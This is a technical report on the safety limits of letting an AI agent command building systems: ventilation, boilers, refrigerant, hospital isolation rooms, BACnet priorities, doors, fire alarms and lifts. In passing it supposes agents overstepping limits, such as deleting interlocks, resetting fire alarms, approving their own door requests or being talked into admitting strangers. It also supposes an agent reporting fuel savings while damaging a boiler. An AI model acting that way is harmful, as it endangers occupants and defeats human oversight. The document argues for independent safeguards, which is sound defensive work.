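A wrong command can burst a water coil, split a duct, start a fire or push infectious air into a hospital corridor. In a well-designed plant, simple devices with their own sensors prevent most of these harms, whether the command came from an agent, an operator or a schedule. Protection is weaker against slower harms, such as stale air, cold rooms and bacteria in hot water, because they often result from commanded values within the equipment's normal range.

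### How fast does harm arrive?

If the agent switches off the air-handling unit while 20 people are in a 200-cubic-metre meeting room, carbon dioxide builds up slowly, by about 30 ppm a minute. The customary estimate, according to *New approach estimating carbon dioxide generation rates building occupants*, is that an adult exhales about 0.3 litres of carbon dioxide a minute (0.005 litres a second). The real figure varies with age, sex, body size and activity. At the customary rate, 20 people add 6 litres a minute to the room's 200,000 litres of air.

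If the room starts at 800 ppm of carbon dioxide, it passes 1,000 after about seven minutes and reaches 2,600 after an hour, ignoring leaks around the doors and windows. It takes about 2 hours and 20 minutes to reach 5,000 ppm, the US workplace limit for an eight-hour average, so somebody has time to notice the problem and open a door. At these levels the carbon dioxide is less of a worry than what builds up with it, such as viruses from anyone who is ill.

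Software can detect the failure before the air gets bad. NIST has published a method and an online calculator for estimating how much carbon dioxide a particular room should contain at set times after people arrive. If the meeting room starts at the outdoor level of 420 ppm and normally gets 10 litres of outdoor air per person per second, after half an hour it should contain about 840 ppm with the ventilation on and 1,320 ppm with it off. A fixed alarm at 2,000 ppm would take about another 20 minutes to go off.

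Other faults do damage before anyone can respond. The times below are rough, and they depend on the weather and the equipment.

| Hazard | Time to harm | Usual protection | Main standard or guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess duct pressure | Seconds | Pressure switch that stops the fan | ASHRAE handbook |
| Reversed pressure in an isolation room | Seconds | Pressure monitor and daily smoke test | ASHRAE/ASHE Standard 170 |
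| Scalding at a tap | Seconds | Mixing valve | Plumbing codes |
| Refrigerant leak | Seconds to minutes | Gas detector that starts fans and an alarm | ASHRAE Standard 15 |
| Overheated boiler | Minutes | High-temperature cutout | ASME CSD-1 |
| Frozen coil | Minutes to hours | Low-temperature switch | ASHRAE handbook |
| Lost ventilation | Tens of minutes | Carbon dioxide alarm | ASHRAE Standard 62.1 |
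| Dangerous indoor heat or cold | Hours | Backup thermostat and alarms | Local housing and workplace rules |
| Legionella in hot water | Days to weeks | Minimum water temperature | ASHRAE Standard 188 |

### Frozen coils, and two kinds of interlock

Suppose that on a January day the outdoor air is at −20 °C and the air returning from the rooms is at 22 °C. With one quarter outdoor air, the mixture entering the air-handling unit is at 11.5 °C. An operator asks for more fresh air, and the agent raises the outdoor share to three quarters, a reasonable setting in May. The mixture falls to −9.5 °C. If the heating coil can't warm this air enough, the water in the cooling coil can freeze and split the tubes.

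The usual protection against a frozen coil is a freezestat, a long, thin tube of refrigerant that runs across the airstream and operates a switch. According to ASHRAE's handbook chapter *Design and Application of Controls*, it trips if any short section of the tube gets too cold, typically at 38 °F (about 3 °C). Sensing short sections matters because indoor and outdoor air often mix poorly, so a stream of much colder air can hit one corner of the coil while the average temperature is well above freezing. An agent that reads only the average would miss it.

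When the freezestat trips, an interlock can stop the fan, or close the outdoor-air damper and open the return damper. *Software vs. Hardwired Interlocks* (Ryan, 2025) describes two ways to build one. In a hardwired interlock, the freezestat operates a relay that cuts power to the fan. In a software interlock, a controller must read the freezestat, run its program and send the right command. Hardwired interlocks are generally more reliable and easier to troubleshoot, but they usually cost more and handle only on/off conditions. Software interlocks are more flexible but depend on a correct program and a working controller.

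Ryan, a commissioning engineer, investigated a building where confusion between hardwired and software interlocks caused nearly $20,000 of damage. A contractor had replaced the control system, and the first cold snap of the winter tripped a freezestat. The hardwired interlock stopped the supply fan as designed. A second interlock should then have closed the outdoor-air damper, but it existed only as a software rule in the old system's documents. The contractor had assumed it was hardwired and never programmed it. The damper stayed open because the building was on its occupied schedule, and a separate intake fan kept blowing cold air onto the coil until the coil burst.

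An ordinary schedule was enough to cause this accident. The repair included adding the missing software rule and extra hardwired interlocks between the fans. Before connecting an agent, an owner should have an engineer deliberately trip each interlock and check what every connected fan, valve and damper does. In Ryan's case, checking only the supply fan would not have revealed the problem.

### Why protection must be independent

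Functional safety is the engineering of systems that must work correctly to prevent harm. One of its basic principles is that protection must be independent of the control system it guards. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard, designers either separate the two or treat the ordinary control system as safety equipment and design and test it much more strictly. Designers of office comfort systems rarely follow the standard in full, but the same reasoning applies to their systems.

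If a supply-air sensor reads eight degrees too high, a freeze-protection rule that uses the same sensor won't trip when the local loop overcools the air. A freezestat with its own tube and its own wire to the fan would still work.

The University of Calgary's *Building Automation System* (2025), a design standard for a campus with very cold winters, requires this kind of separation. Each freezestat has two sets of contacts. Installers wire one directly to the supply fan's starter or speed drive, and the other sends the freezestat's status to the BAS. An operator or agent can see that the freezestat has tripped but can't stop it from shutting off the fan. The university also forbids manual overrides on relays in safety circuits.

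Interlocks that are independent of the controller matter most when an agent can change the controller's programs. Such an agent could delete a software interlock, perhaps while trying to fix an alarm that kept stopping a fan, but it can't remove a hardwired one. Before giving an agent this access, an owner should find out which interlocks exist only as software and hardwire the ones that prevent serious damage.

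Even an independent device can fail, so frequent trips are a warning. Suppose a freezestat fails to act once in every 100 times it is needed. The coil would then freeze about once in 1,000 years if the plant needs the freezestat once in ten years, but about once in five years if an agent's commands trip it every week of a 20-week winter. Staff should therefore investigate every trip, even if nothing broke.

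### Ducts and fans

If an agent closes most of the dampers on a floor while the supply fan runs at full speed, duct pressure can rise within seconds. The fan's control loop normally slows the fan in time, but it can't if someone has fixed the fan's speed manually.

ASHRAE recommends a separate pressure limit switch on larger fan systems, and wherever fire or smoke dampers could close off much of the airflow. The switch cuts power to the fan, but a large fan's heavy wheel keeps turning and can still damage the duct. Systems with large fans therefore also need relief doors or dampers that let the air out.

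A person should have to reset the limit switch by hand. Otherwise, an agent that mistook the trip for a nuisance alarm could keep restarting the fan. Calgary requires supply fans to stay off until conditions return to normal and an operator has cleared the alarm. If operators can clear alarms from a screen, the owner also needs to prevent the agent's account from clearing them.

Cooling towers release heat from the chillers outdoors. In freezing weather, staff may run a tower's fan backwards to melt ice, but reversing the fan at speed could wreck it. ASHRAE calls for a timed interlock that lets the fan stop before it reverses, and for a hardwired switch that shuts the fan down if it vibrates too much.

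### Boilers and electric heaters

An electric heater inside a duct can overheat and may start a fire when air stops flowing over it. An agent could create this danger by switching off a fan to save energy while the heater is still on. According to ASHRAE, the heater needs an interlock that cuts its power when the fan stops and an airflow switch that does the same if a closed damper blocks the air. It also needs two high-temperature limits, one that resets itself and one that someone must reset by hand. Installers generally set the manual-reset limit independently, and it cuts all current if the other controls fail.

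Boilers usually come from the factory with safety controls, including cutouts for high temperature and flame failure. CSD-1, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), also requires a manual shutdown switch just outside the boiler room for boilers with a fuel input below about 3.7 megawatts. Controls that installers add on site must leave the safety controls working in every mode. If an agent sets an extreme water temperature, the boiler should therefore shut down and leave the building cold rather than explode.

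These cutouts don't catch a setpoint that is too low. In many older boilers, return water below about 60 °C makes the flue gas condense, which corrodes the boiler. An agent that lowers the setpoint could report a small fuel saving every week while the corrosion shortens the boiler's life. Newer condensing boilers work best with cooler water, so the right minimum depends on the boiler model, and an engineer should set it in the boiler's own controller.

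### Refrigerant leaks

Chillers and heat pumps contain refrigerants, some of which are toxic or flammable, and a large leak can also displace the air in a closed plant room. ASHRAE Standard 15 is the main US standard for these hazards, and an addendum on plant-room ventilation (ASHRAE, 2024) requires a detector where leaking refrigerant would collect. The detector must trigger an alarm and start the ventilation at a refrigerant concentration no higher than the exposure limit for workers.

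The required airflow depends on the mass of refrigerant in the room's largest system. For most refrigerants, it is 0.070 times the square root of that mass, with airflow in cubic metres per second and mass in kilograms. A system with 100 kilograms needs at least 0.7 cubic metres per second, and one with 400 kilograms needs 1.4.

An agent might treat an exhaust fan running in an empty machinery room as wasted energy, even when the fan is providing emergency ventilation. For the mildly flammable refrigerants known as A2L, which many new air conditioners use, where the ASHRAE standard calls for a manual reset of the emergency ventilation, the reset must be inside the machinery room. This prevents anyone from cancelling the ventilation from a screen or through an agent.

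A2L refrigerants also bring the hazard into occupied rooms. *ASHRAE Standard 15 Offers Contractors Guidance and Flexibility*, a Contracting Business article, reports that systems with a high probability of leaking into a room must sound an alarm within 30 seconds of detecting a leak and begin to reduce the danger within another 15 seconds. The response can include running fans, fully opening room dampers and switching off electric heaters in the ducts.

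Some of this equipment belongs to the BAS, so an agent could be holding a damper shut when the leak response has to open it. The leak response must override the agent's commands, and the installer should test this with the agent running. The rules also change between editions, and ASHRAE (2025) revised those on A2L refrigerant quantities and ventilation again in October 2025.

### Hospital isolation rooms

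A hospital keeps a patient with tuberculosis in a room at slightly lower pressure than the corridor, so that air flows in under the door instead of carrying germs out. Curry International Tuberculosis Center's *Airborne Infection Isolation Rooms* (2023) recommends a minimum difference of 2.5 pascals, about the pressure of a quarter of a millimetre of water. Hospitals often aim for 12.5 pascals because lifts, doors and wind can cancel out a smaller difference. The room also needs at least 12 air changes an hour.

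In one of the center's examples, ducts supply 270 cubic metres of air an hour, and exhaust fans remove about 440 from the room and its bathroom. The other 170 enters under the door. Suppose the patient feels warm and an agent raises the supply of cool air to 500 cubic metres an hour. The room now receives more air than the fans remove, and within seconds air starts to flow into the corridor. A VAV box could do the same in response to a thermostat, and the center advises against using VAV boxes in these rooms.

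ASHRAE/ASHE Standard 170, which covers ventilation in health care buildings, requires a permanent visual pressure monitor for each isolation room, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Focus* (2017). Older evidence shows that a monitor alone isn't enough. *Identification of Factors That Disrupt Negative Air Pressurization of Respiratory Isolation Rooms* (Pavelchak, DePersis and colleagues, 2000) describes smoke tests of 140 rooms in New York State from 1992 to 1998. Air flowed the wrong way in 38% of them. In half of the 38 rooms with continuous monitors, the monitor showed the opposite of the true direction.

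Modern monitors may be much better, but a daily visual check takes very little effort. In one of the New York facilities, staff doing a daily smoke test discovered that the computerised system controlling and monitoring the ventilation had malfunctioned in the room of a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis. The test caught the fault because it did not depend on that system.

Lower pressure in a patient's room can draw in mould spores through gaps in the walls and ceiling, which is dangerous for someone with a weak immune system. *A Guide to Investigating Suspected Outbreaks of Mucormycosis in Healthcare* describes three probable cases and one suspected case of a serious mould infection. Investigators concluded that the likely cause was placing patients in a negative-pressure room when they didn't need one. Patients who need protection from outside germs belong in a room at higher pressure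 than the corridor. Because the safe pressure depends on the patient, and the BAS may not record who is in the room, hospital staff and not an agent should choose the pressure mode.

### Hot water

Legionella bacteria, which can cause a severe form of pneumonia, multiply in lukewarm water. Buildings therefore commonly store hot water at about 60 °C, but water that hot can cause a serious burn within seconds. A thermostatic mixing valve solves this conflict by blending in cold water before the water reaches the tap. It works mechanically and takes no commands from the BAS.

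An agent that lowered the hot water tank's temperature from 60 °C to 45 °C would save energy without tripping any cutout. The tap water would feel the same, because the mixing valves already cool it to around that temperature. Bacteria could then multiply for weeks before anyone fell ill. ASHRAE's handbook chapter gives a related warning that lowering a boiler's water temperature in mild weather saves energy, but the water must stay hot enough to kill bacteria if the boiler also heats the tap water.

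ASHRAE Standard 188, which covers Legionella, requires a building water management programme that sets limits for the water system and regularly checks that the water stays within them. The minimum tank temperature should be set in the water heater's own controller, where an agent can't change it. Staff also need an alarm if the water in the tank or return pipes gets too cool.

### Dangerous heat and cold

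ASHRAE suggests heating an empty building at night only to about 13 °C to 16 °C, which prevents freezing. The World Health Organization recommends at least 18 °C in cold seasons to protect health, and more for vulnerable groups. A night setting that is fine for an office could therefore harm residents in a care home, and a frost thermostat that switches on at 5 °C would protect only the pipes. A care home needs a backup thermostat with a limit chosen for its residents, wired so that it can turn on the heating without the BAS.

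If an agent switches off many air-handling units at once to save power, the flow of water through the chillers can drop suddenly. If the controls respond too slowly, the chillers' own protection shuts them down, which may leave the building without cooling. Starting and stopping units a few at a time reduces the risk. Backup cooling is hard to provide, so staff in a building with vulnerable people also need a room-temperature alarm that doesn't pass through the agent, and a cooler place to take people.

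### What happens when power or control fails

Many valves and dampers have spring-return actuators. The motor winds a spring as it moves the valve or damper, and if the power fails, the spring returns the valve or damper to a fixed position that engineers chose when they selected the equipment.

At Calgary, the valves for preheating incoming air open when power fails, so hot water can keep the coils from freezing. Chilled-water valves close. Valves that feed hot water to heat exchangers open, but those that feed steam close, presumably because steam could overheat water that has stopped moving. The valves for reheating air for individual rooms stay where they were, and the dampers in room air boxes don't need springs.

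These choices suit a Canadian winter. In July, an open heating valve could overheat the rooms if the boiler were still running. A closed outdoor-air damper protects a coil in January but cuts off fresh air in every season. A spring can return a valve or damper to only one position, so engineers usually choose the one that prevents the worst damage and accept some discomfort at other times of the year.

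A spring-return actuator also does not protect against a bad command while the power is on. If the agent's server crashes, the valves and dampers still have power, and the local controllers keep following the last command they received. Their behavior after that depends on how BACnet stores the command.

### The BACnet priority array

Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* gives the standard uses of the array's 16 slots, where 1 ranks highest:

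- 1: manual life safety
- 2: automatic life safety
- 5: critical equipment control
- 6: minimum on and off times
- 8: manual operator

Each site can assign the other levels. The point uses the value in the highest-ranked occupied slot. To withdraw a command, the sender writes NULL, an empty value, to the same slot. Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* explains that the point uses a stored default if all 16 slots are empty, and that a command sent without a priority goes into slot 16.

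Suppose a schedule writes the supply-air setpoint at priority 16, the agent writes at 13 and operators write at 8.

| Time | Event | Slot 8 | Slot 13 | Slot 16 | Setpoint in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | Schedule writes 13 °C | Empty | Empty | 13 °C | 13 °C |
| 9:00 | Agent writes 16 °C to save chilled water | Empty | 16 °C | 13 °C | 16 °C |
| 10:00 | Meeting room gets warm, and an operator writes 12 °C | 12 °C | 16 °C | 13 °C | 12 °C |
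| 11:30 | Agent's server crashes | 12 °C | 16 °C | 13 °C | 12 °C |
| 12:00 | Operator releases slot 8 | Empty | 16 °C | 13 °C | 16 °C |
| 15:00 | Technician releases slot 13 | Empty | Empty | 13 °C | 13 °C |

At noon the setpoint went to 16 °C, a value from an agent that had stopped running half an hour earlier. The operator may have expected the schedule's 13 °C. Without the technician, the agent's old command could have stayed in force for months, overriding any changes to the schedule.

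An agent should release its slots when it shuts down, but it can't do this after a crash, so a separate program needs to release them if the agent stops responding. The value at the next lower priority, which then takes effect, also has to be safe. If the schedule's slot is empty, the point uses its stored default, which perhaps nobody has checked since installation.

Site conventions can conflict with the agent's priority level. Siemens' *Lighting Control* assigns level 13 to a manual function in the Desigo system. An agent that wrote to a light at 13 could replace a person's command instead of ranking below it, because each level holds only one value. Beckhoff's *Priority controller* gives an example with the control program at 15, local manual controls at 7 and frost protection at 5, where an agent at 13 would override the program but not the frost protection.

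The priority array protects equipment only if the agent writes at the right priority level. Classic BACnet doesn't enforce this, so separate software should lock the agent to that level. Some points have no priority array, so a new value overwrites the old one and there is no command to release. For those points, the software needs to save the original value before the agent changes it.

A hardwired interlock operates independently of the priority array. If a freezestat cuts power to a fan, the fan stops even with an "on" command in slot 1. The BAS may still show the command as "on", so an agent needs to check whether the fan is running. Calgary requires a current sensor on every fan and pump for this purpose.

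### Harm that an interlock doesn't catch

Designers choose interlocks for the hazards they expect. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Section 25 5911*, a specification for control panels, lists five shutdown signals: fire alarm, freeze protection, high pressure, low pressure and manual shutdown. None of these responds to stale air or a cold room, though the specification tells designers to add other signals if a project needs them.

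An interlock that protects equipment can make conditions worse for people. When the freezestat stops the supply fan to protect the coil, the 20 people in the meeting room lose their fresh air, and carbon dioxide starts to rise by 30 ppm a minute. Stopping the fan is still the right choice because people can leave the room, but someone has to tell them, so the freezestat alarm should go to staff in the building as well as to the maintenance contractor.

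Technicians sometimes bypass an interlock to test or repair equipment, and may forget to restore it. An agent cannot detect a bypass made with a temporary wire across a switch. The safest routine is to suspend the agent's write access to that equipment before the work starts and restore it only after someone has tested the interlock.

The hardest commands to catch are harmful but within the permitted range. Suppose an agent halves the meeting room's outdoor air from 10 litres per person per second to 5. In a long meeting, carbon dioxide levels off at about 1,420 ppm instead of 920, and everyone breathes about twice as much of each other's exhaled air. No equipment limit trips, because the damper is in a normal position and the fan and coils work properly. A carbon dioxide sensor could reveal the change, but only if it reads correctly and its alarm limit is low enough.

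## Should an agent be able to operate doors, fire systems or lifts?

An agent can safely read from fire alarms, smoke control and lifts, but it should have no way to command them. The answer for doors is less clear-cut. Letting an agent open one door for a few seconds, for someone a person has already approved, adds little risk, but letting it keep people in or decide who may enter next month adds a lot.

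Building codes already limit some of the harm an agent could do, because they normally require that people be able to leave regardless of what the access control system commands. They don't protect a building against an agent that lets the wrong person in.

### Locks and power failures

When the power fails, a fail-safe lock unlocks because it needs power to stay locked, while a fail-secure lock stays locked because it needs power to unlock. iDigHardware's *Fail Safe vs Fail Secure* (2012), a guide to door hardware since updated for the 2024 codes, explains that both terms usually describe the outside of the door. On the inside, the handle or push bar normally works mechanically, with or without power.

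Electromagnetic locks are the main exception. A magnet on the frame holds a steel plate on the door, and turning an ordinary handle doesn't release it. People inside depend on a sensor, a button or a switch built into the door hardware to cut the magnet's power. These locks are always fail-safe, but they are the locks most likely to affect people trying to leave if there is a control error, so an owner should find them all before connecting an agent.

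A fail-safe lock is not always the safer choice. An electric strike (a powered catch in the door frame) must be fail-secure on a fire door so that the door stays latched against the fire. Fail-safe locks also leave a building open to anyone during a power cut. An agent with no access to the door system could still unlock a door if it can switch off electrical circuits to save energy and one of them feeds a magnetic lock with no backup supply. An electrician should trace what each circuit feeds before the agent gets control of it.

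### Free exit and its exceptions

Many US states and cities base their rules on the International Building Code. The *2021 International Building Code* (2021) requires exit doors to open from the inside without a key, special knowledge or effort. A single motion must normally release every latch and lock. MeyerFire's *Introduction to Means of Egress* (2023), a training course, calls it a myth that exits can stay locked as long as the fire alarm releases them. People may need to get out before a smoke detector goes off, or for a reason other than fire.

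The code allows some exceptions. The table is based on iDigHardware's *Decoded Fire Protection System Requirements for Special Locking Arrangements* (2026), which covers the 2024 edition.

| Door | Leaving normally | Fire alarm or sprinklers | Power failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary card-controlled door | Free | Exit stays free | Exit stays free |
| Magnetic lock with a sensor | Sensor or button releases it | Unlocks until someone resets the alarm | Unlocks |
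| Delayed exit | Opens after 15 seconds, or 30 with approval | Unlocks at once | Unlocks |
| Controlled exit in some health care units | Staff unlock it | Unlocks, except in some psychiatric and newborn units | Unlocks, with the same exceptions |
| Stair door, from the stair back to a floor | May be locked | Unlocks | Unlocks |
| Lift lobby with no direct exit | May be locked | Unlocks until someone resets the alarm | Unlocks |

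A delayed exit lock, common in shops, slows down thieves without trapping anyone. Pushing on the door starts a countdown, an alarm sounds, and the door unlocks when the time is up. According to iDigHardware's *Decoded Delayed Egress Locks* (2026), the countdown must start after at most three seconds of pushing with no more than 15 pounds of force (67 newtons).

NFPA 101, the Life Safety Code of the US National Fire Protection Association, sets the same times, but the IBC also requires a switch that lets staff release the lock remotely, and in most buildings it allows only one such lock on each exit route. NFPA 101's section on these locks doesn't require the switch, and for most types of building the code doesn't limit how many an exit route can have. Three doors in a row could therefore delay someone for 45 seconds. An agent that could change doors from ordinary to delayed exit might create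 such a route by accident, even if every door stayed within its own limit.

Both codes require someone to rearm the lock manually after it releases. This gives security staff a chance to find out why somebody pushed the door. They would lose that chance if an agent rearmed the lock remotely to clear an alert.

EN 13637 is a European product standard for electrically controlled exits. Its text, CEN's *Building hardware* (2015), requires a "fail safe" exit to release if the power is cut or if any one electrical component or connection between its main parts fails. *Enhancing Building Safety*, from the British trade association DHF, lists a delay of 15 seconds, a double delay of up to 180 seconds and a mode that denies exit altogether. Security staff might use this last mode to keep people off an escape route that has become dangerous.

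Using the standard to measure fire escape performance is voluntary, and CEN lets each country decide whether to allow delayed or denied exit. Someone must activate denied exit manually, and authorised staff must supervise the central panel that controls it. That panel may be linked to the building management system, but an agent should have no access through the link, because it could misjudge which route is dangerous and close the safe one.

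The UK certification body NSI says that exit through an escape door should be controlled "by exception only". NSI also warns about a common retrofit, in which an installer adds a magnetic lock to a door that already has a working handle. If people must now press a button before turning the handle, the door no longer meets the rules for escape. An owner who adds such locks so that an agent can manage old doors may therefore break the rules even if the agent never operates them.

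### Fire alarms and smoke control

A fire alarm panel may sit idle for years and then have to work while cables burn and the power fails. Codes therefore often require "listed" equipment, which an independent laboratory has tested for that job. If a fire detection system exchanges control signals with smoke control, the municipal code of Bellevue, Washington, requires the system's control unit to meet UL 864, the US standard for fire alarm control units, and to be listed for smoke control. The system must also confirm that equipment has responded. A language model is a poor fit for this job because its answers can vary.

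Fire alarm systems usually share data in one direction only. *Integrating Fire Alarm Systems with Building Automation and Control Systems* (Bushby, 2001) describes a gateway with all the fire alarm equipment on one side. Other systems can get information through it but can't interfere with that equipment. MSA Safety's *Fire Alarm Control Panels* states that the company's gateway isn't UL 864 approved, so the data it passes on is for information only and must not trigger an alarm or fire suppression. Separation also saves money because, according to Beckhoff (2025), an owner can add such a gateway to an existing building without having the fire alarm system approved again.

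A BAS can typically use a gateway to read which detector has gone off, whether the panel has a fault and whether a smoke fan is running. It should not be able to silence or reset an alarm, disable a detector or take a fan out of its emergency mode. Bushby, who worked at NIST, stressed that only authorised staff should silence or reset alarms. At the time, the BACnet committee was adding a command to the protocol that could do both, so the gateway needs to block it.

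Resetting a fire alarm can also relock doors, because some locks stay open only until someone resets the alarm. An agent that judged an alarm to be false and reset it could relock lift lobby doors during an evacuation.

The required degree of separation depends on the building. *UFC 3-600-01*, the US military's fire protection criteria, requires a stand-alone fire alarm and allows a connection to energy management only for monitoring. GSA's *7.9 Fire Alarm Systems*, older criteria for federal buildings, prohibits integration with building automation. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Integrating Fire Alarm Systems*, from about 2009, describes a looser approach in NFPA 72, the US fire alarm code. Under that code, an owner may combine a fire alarm with any other system, but fire functions take priority over everything except mass emergency messages, and any shared signalling circuit needs a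 listed barrier gateway.

Smoke control makes full separation difficult, because it often uses the same fans and dampers as everyday ventilation. Johnson Controls' *Metasys Smoke Control System* is a BAS listed under UL 864. The owner of a building with such a system can't assume that every point labelled "ventilation" is harmless. The agent's account needs to exclude the smoke control points, and the owner should ask the manufacturer whether connecting an agent affects the listing.

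#### The firefighters' panel

The Code of Massachusetts Regulations, in *Fire-fighter's smoke control panel*, gives the firefighters' panel for these fans the highest priority of any control point in the building. Other controls can act on a fan or damper only while its switch on the panel is set to "auto". The panel must also be able to override freezestats and high-temperature cutouts, so firefighters can run a fan to clear smoke on a night at −20 °C even if the cold bursts a coil.

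An agent that has no information about the fire might treat that fan as a fault and keep trying to stop it. The panel would override the agent, but the repeated commands could clutter the alarm list just when operators need it. The agent's software should therefore suspend all of its write access as soon as the fire alarm sounds, and a person should restore it.

Ventilation can also hold a door shut. In some tall buildings, fans blow air into the stairwell to keep smoke out. Baiamonte's *The proposed amendments to the 2024 IBC to Chapter 9* reproduces a rule that keeps these stairwells at 25 to 87 pascals above the pressure in the building. At 87 pascals, the air pushes on a two-square-metre door with 174 newtons. Someone pushing near the handle, far from the hinges, needs roughly 90 newtons to open the door into the stairwell, plus whatever the door closer adds. If an agent ran the exhaust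 fans on that floor at full speed, they would lower the pressure there and make the door harder to open. Doubling the pressure difference would raise the force needed above the 133 newtons that the code allows for a similar design.

The same code requires the ventilation for such stairs to be independent of other ventilation systems. Before people move in, testers must also measure the pressure across smoke barriers in every smoke control condition and check that the firefighters' panel can override the controls. If an agent is added later, testers should repeat these tests with the agent running.

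### Lifts

A fire signal takes a lift out of normal service and recalls it to a set floor, or to another if necessary, where firefighters can take it over. According to Consulting-Specifying Engineer, US lift rules also require an automatic power cut if sprinkler water could make the lift unsafe, since water can short-circuit the equipment and get onto the brakes. The power must go off before or as the water arrives. An agent that delayed the recall could leave people in a lift when its power goes off, so agents should not be able to control the recall or the power cut. An agent could still do useful work without this risk by reading fault reports and arranging repairs. It could also call a lift for a visitor through the same interface as a passenger's button, provided that the lift's own controller still determines whether it is safe to move.

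### A contractor at the side door

Suppose someone messages the agent at 19:30 to say that a contractor is outside the side door and needs to get in to repair a chiller. The office is empty and the nearest guard is ten minutes away.

If someone claiming to be a contractor messages the agent to ask for a door to be opened, a name and work order number are weak evidence of identity, because many people may have seen both. The contractor could use a temporary badge at the door's reader, or enter a one-time code sent to a phone number already on file. Ordinary software should check the badge or code and tell the agent whether it is valid. If the model did the check itself, a persuasive message could lead it to accept a stranger.

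A genuine contractor may still have no reason to be in the building that night. Someone responsible for the building must have approved a visit by this person, through this door, on this date. The agent can help by matching a vague request such as "I'm here about the chiller" to the right visit in the calendar. It must not be able to create or edit visits, since it could then approve its own request.

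If everything matches, the door unlocks for ten seconds. The door controller should time this so that the door relocks even if the agent crashes. If the door stayed unlocked until 7:00 the next morning, strangers could enter for more than 4,000 times as long. Relocking affects only entry, so the contractor can still leave at any time.

The log should record the request, the approved visit, the identity check, the command and whether the door opened, in a file that the agent can't change. It won't show how many people walked in, so a camera or a guard has to count them.

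The agent will sometimes be wrong, and wrongly opening a door can cost far more than wrongly refusing to. Suppose that refusing a legitimate contractor costs $20 of their time until a guard arrives, and that letting in the wrong person costs $5,000 on average. Opening the door then makes sense only if the chance that the request is false is below 20 in 5,020, or about 1 in 250. It would be hard to show that a model can judge a message that accurately. Checking for a badge and an approved visit is much more likely to meet that standard.

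An emergency makes waiting more expensive. If a burst pipe is doing $500 of damage a minute, a ten-minute wait costs $5,000, as much as letting in the wrong person, and opening the door makes sense even if the visitor is as likely to be dishonest as honest. But a dishonest visitor would also claim to be in a hurry. The agent should look for evidence that doesn't come from the visitor, such as a reading from a leak detector in the plant room, and phone a person to decide whether to open the door.

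### Unlocking, locking and granting access

Issuing a badge gives more access than releasing a door because the badge keeps working without further action by the agent. A single badge might open 12 doors for 90 days. If the agent issued it by mistake, staff might not notice until they reviewed the list of badges.

Locking a door can keep out a nurse, a rescuer or someone who has left the building without a coat, even though it usually seems like the cautious choice. A mistaken lockdown can do this at every entrance at once. Locking a single door and starting a lockdown should therefore require separate permissions, because a single permission to "manage doors" would be too broad.

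| Command | Possible harm | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock one door for seconds | A stranger enters | Agent may act after an identity check and an approved visit |
| Keep a door unlocked | Many strangers enter | A person approves, and the door controller enforces an end time |
| Lock the outside of a door | Someone who needs to enter can't | Automatic after a short release; a person orders a lockdown |
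| Delay or deny exit | People can't escape | No function for the agent |
| Grant or extend a badge | Repeated entry, perhaps for months | The manager of that area approves, with an expiry date |
| Suspend a badge | An employee can't get in | Agent may suspend one reported lost; a person reviews it |

Suspending a lost badge is a good candidate for automation. Whoever finds the badge may be able to use it until it is suspended, while a mistaken suspension inconveniences one person, who can still leave the building. A limit of one or two suspensions an hour would stop the agent from locking out a whole department.

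### What suppliers offer

Honeywell's LenelS2 security suite, which the company plans to unveil in early 2027, is mainly for operators. It will rank alarms, add context to them, spot unusual activity and guide staff through a response, according to Climate Control News. The announcement mentions no function that unlocks doors or changes access rights. A buyer should still ask whether any step in a guided response can send a command, and whether the log would attribute that command to the operator or the software.

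Some camera systems also let a guard search video by typing a description, such as "red rucksack near the loading bay". Searching only reads data, but false matches can send guards after innocent people. If a search covers 5,000 people and wrongly matches 1% of them, the guard gets about 50 wrong people along with the right one. A match therefore justifies watching the footage, but not locking somebody out.

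Language models are also well suited to drafting changes to access rights, but this is riskier. A manager might ask for the new cleaners to have the same access as the old ones. The old cleaners may have collected rights over the years that nobody removed, such as access to the server room. The software should list every door and time the change covers before anyone approves it. The person responsible for those rooms should give the approval, even if someone else made the request.

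Honeywell has announced two fire safety products that wouldn't require an agent to command a fire panel. One, Incident Command, shows emergency crews live data from the building. The other is a detector that can distinguish fire from steam, dust and mist, which is a better way to reduce false alarms than letting a language model dismiss them afterwards.

### Records of people's movements

Badge records show when people arrive, how long they stay, and perhaps how often they visit a prayer room or a doctor's office. Searching them used to require someone who knew the security software. With a language model, any manager with access could ask who most often left before five o'clock last month.

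The simplest protection is to give an agent less data. To ventilate a meeting room, it needs to know that 20 people are inside but not who they are. For security work, the software can require a reason for each search for a named person, log the search and delete old movement records on a fixed schedule. The agent's own logs need the same care, because they may include prompts that contain badge records. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, those records also leave the building.

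There is a good safety reason to keep some of this data. Bushby points out that it could help firefighters decide where to look for people and avoid dangerous areas that are empty. But a badge list isn't an accurate headcount, because people can leave without using a badge and several can walk in behind one person. Firefighters might search an empty floor or miss a visitor who isn't on the list. The list should go straight to the emergency crew, with a warning about its limits.

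### Is some authority worth the risk?

The best argument for letting an agent act is that the alternatives are poor. Guards who face mostly false alarms, as at Nvidia's Voyager building, may miss a real one, and an agent can compare an alarm with camera and badge data in seconds. In a building with nobody on duty at night, staff may prop a door open or share a code with every contractor. An agent that properly checked a visitor's identity and released the door for ten seconds would be safer than either. People can also fall for a convincing story, and a guard at 3 a.m. may check less carefully than software.

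However, relocking a door doesn't remove an intruder who has already entered. An agent can also repeat the same mistake at every building it manages, while a careless guard usually affects only one. And doors have no equivalent of a freezestat, because a lock can't sense that the person walking through shouldn't be there.

An owner who wants to try this could start with the door to an outer lobby that has a second locked door behind it. If the agent lets in the wrong person, that person still can't reach the offices. Staff can compare several months of the agent's decisions with their own before letting it control another door.

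## How can an agent's commands be checked before they reach equipment?

An agent's commands can be checked by a command gateway, which is ordinary software between the agent and the building network that accepts, alters or rejects each command according to fixed rules. It can reliably stop extreme values, sudden changes and writes to forbidden points. It is weaker against commands that look normal but do harm because of their timing, how they combine with other commands, or a bad sensor reading.

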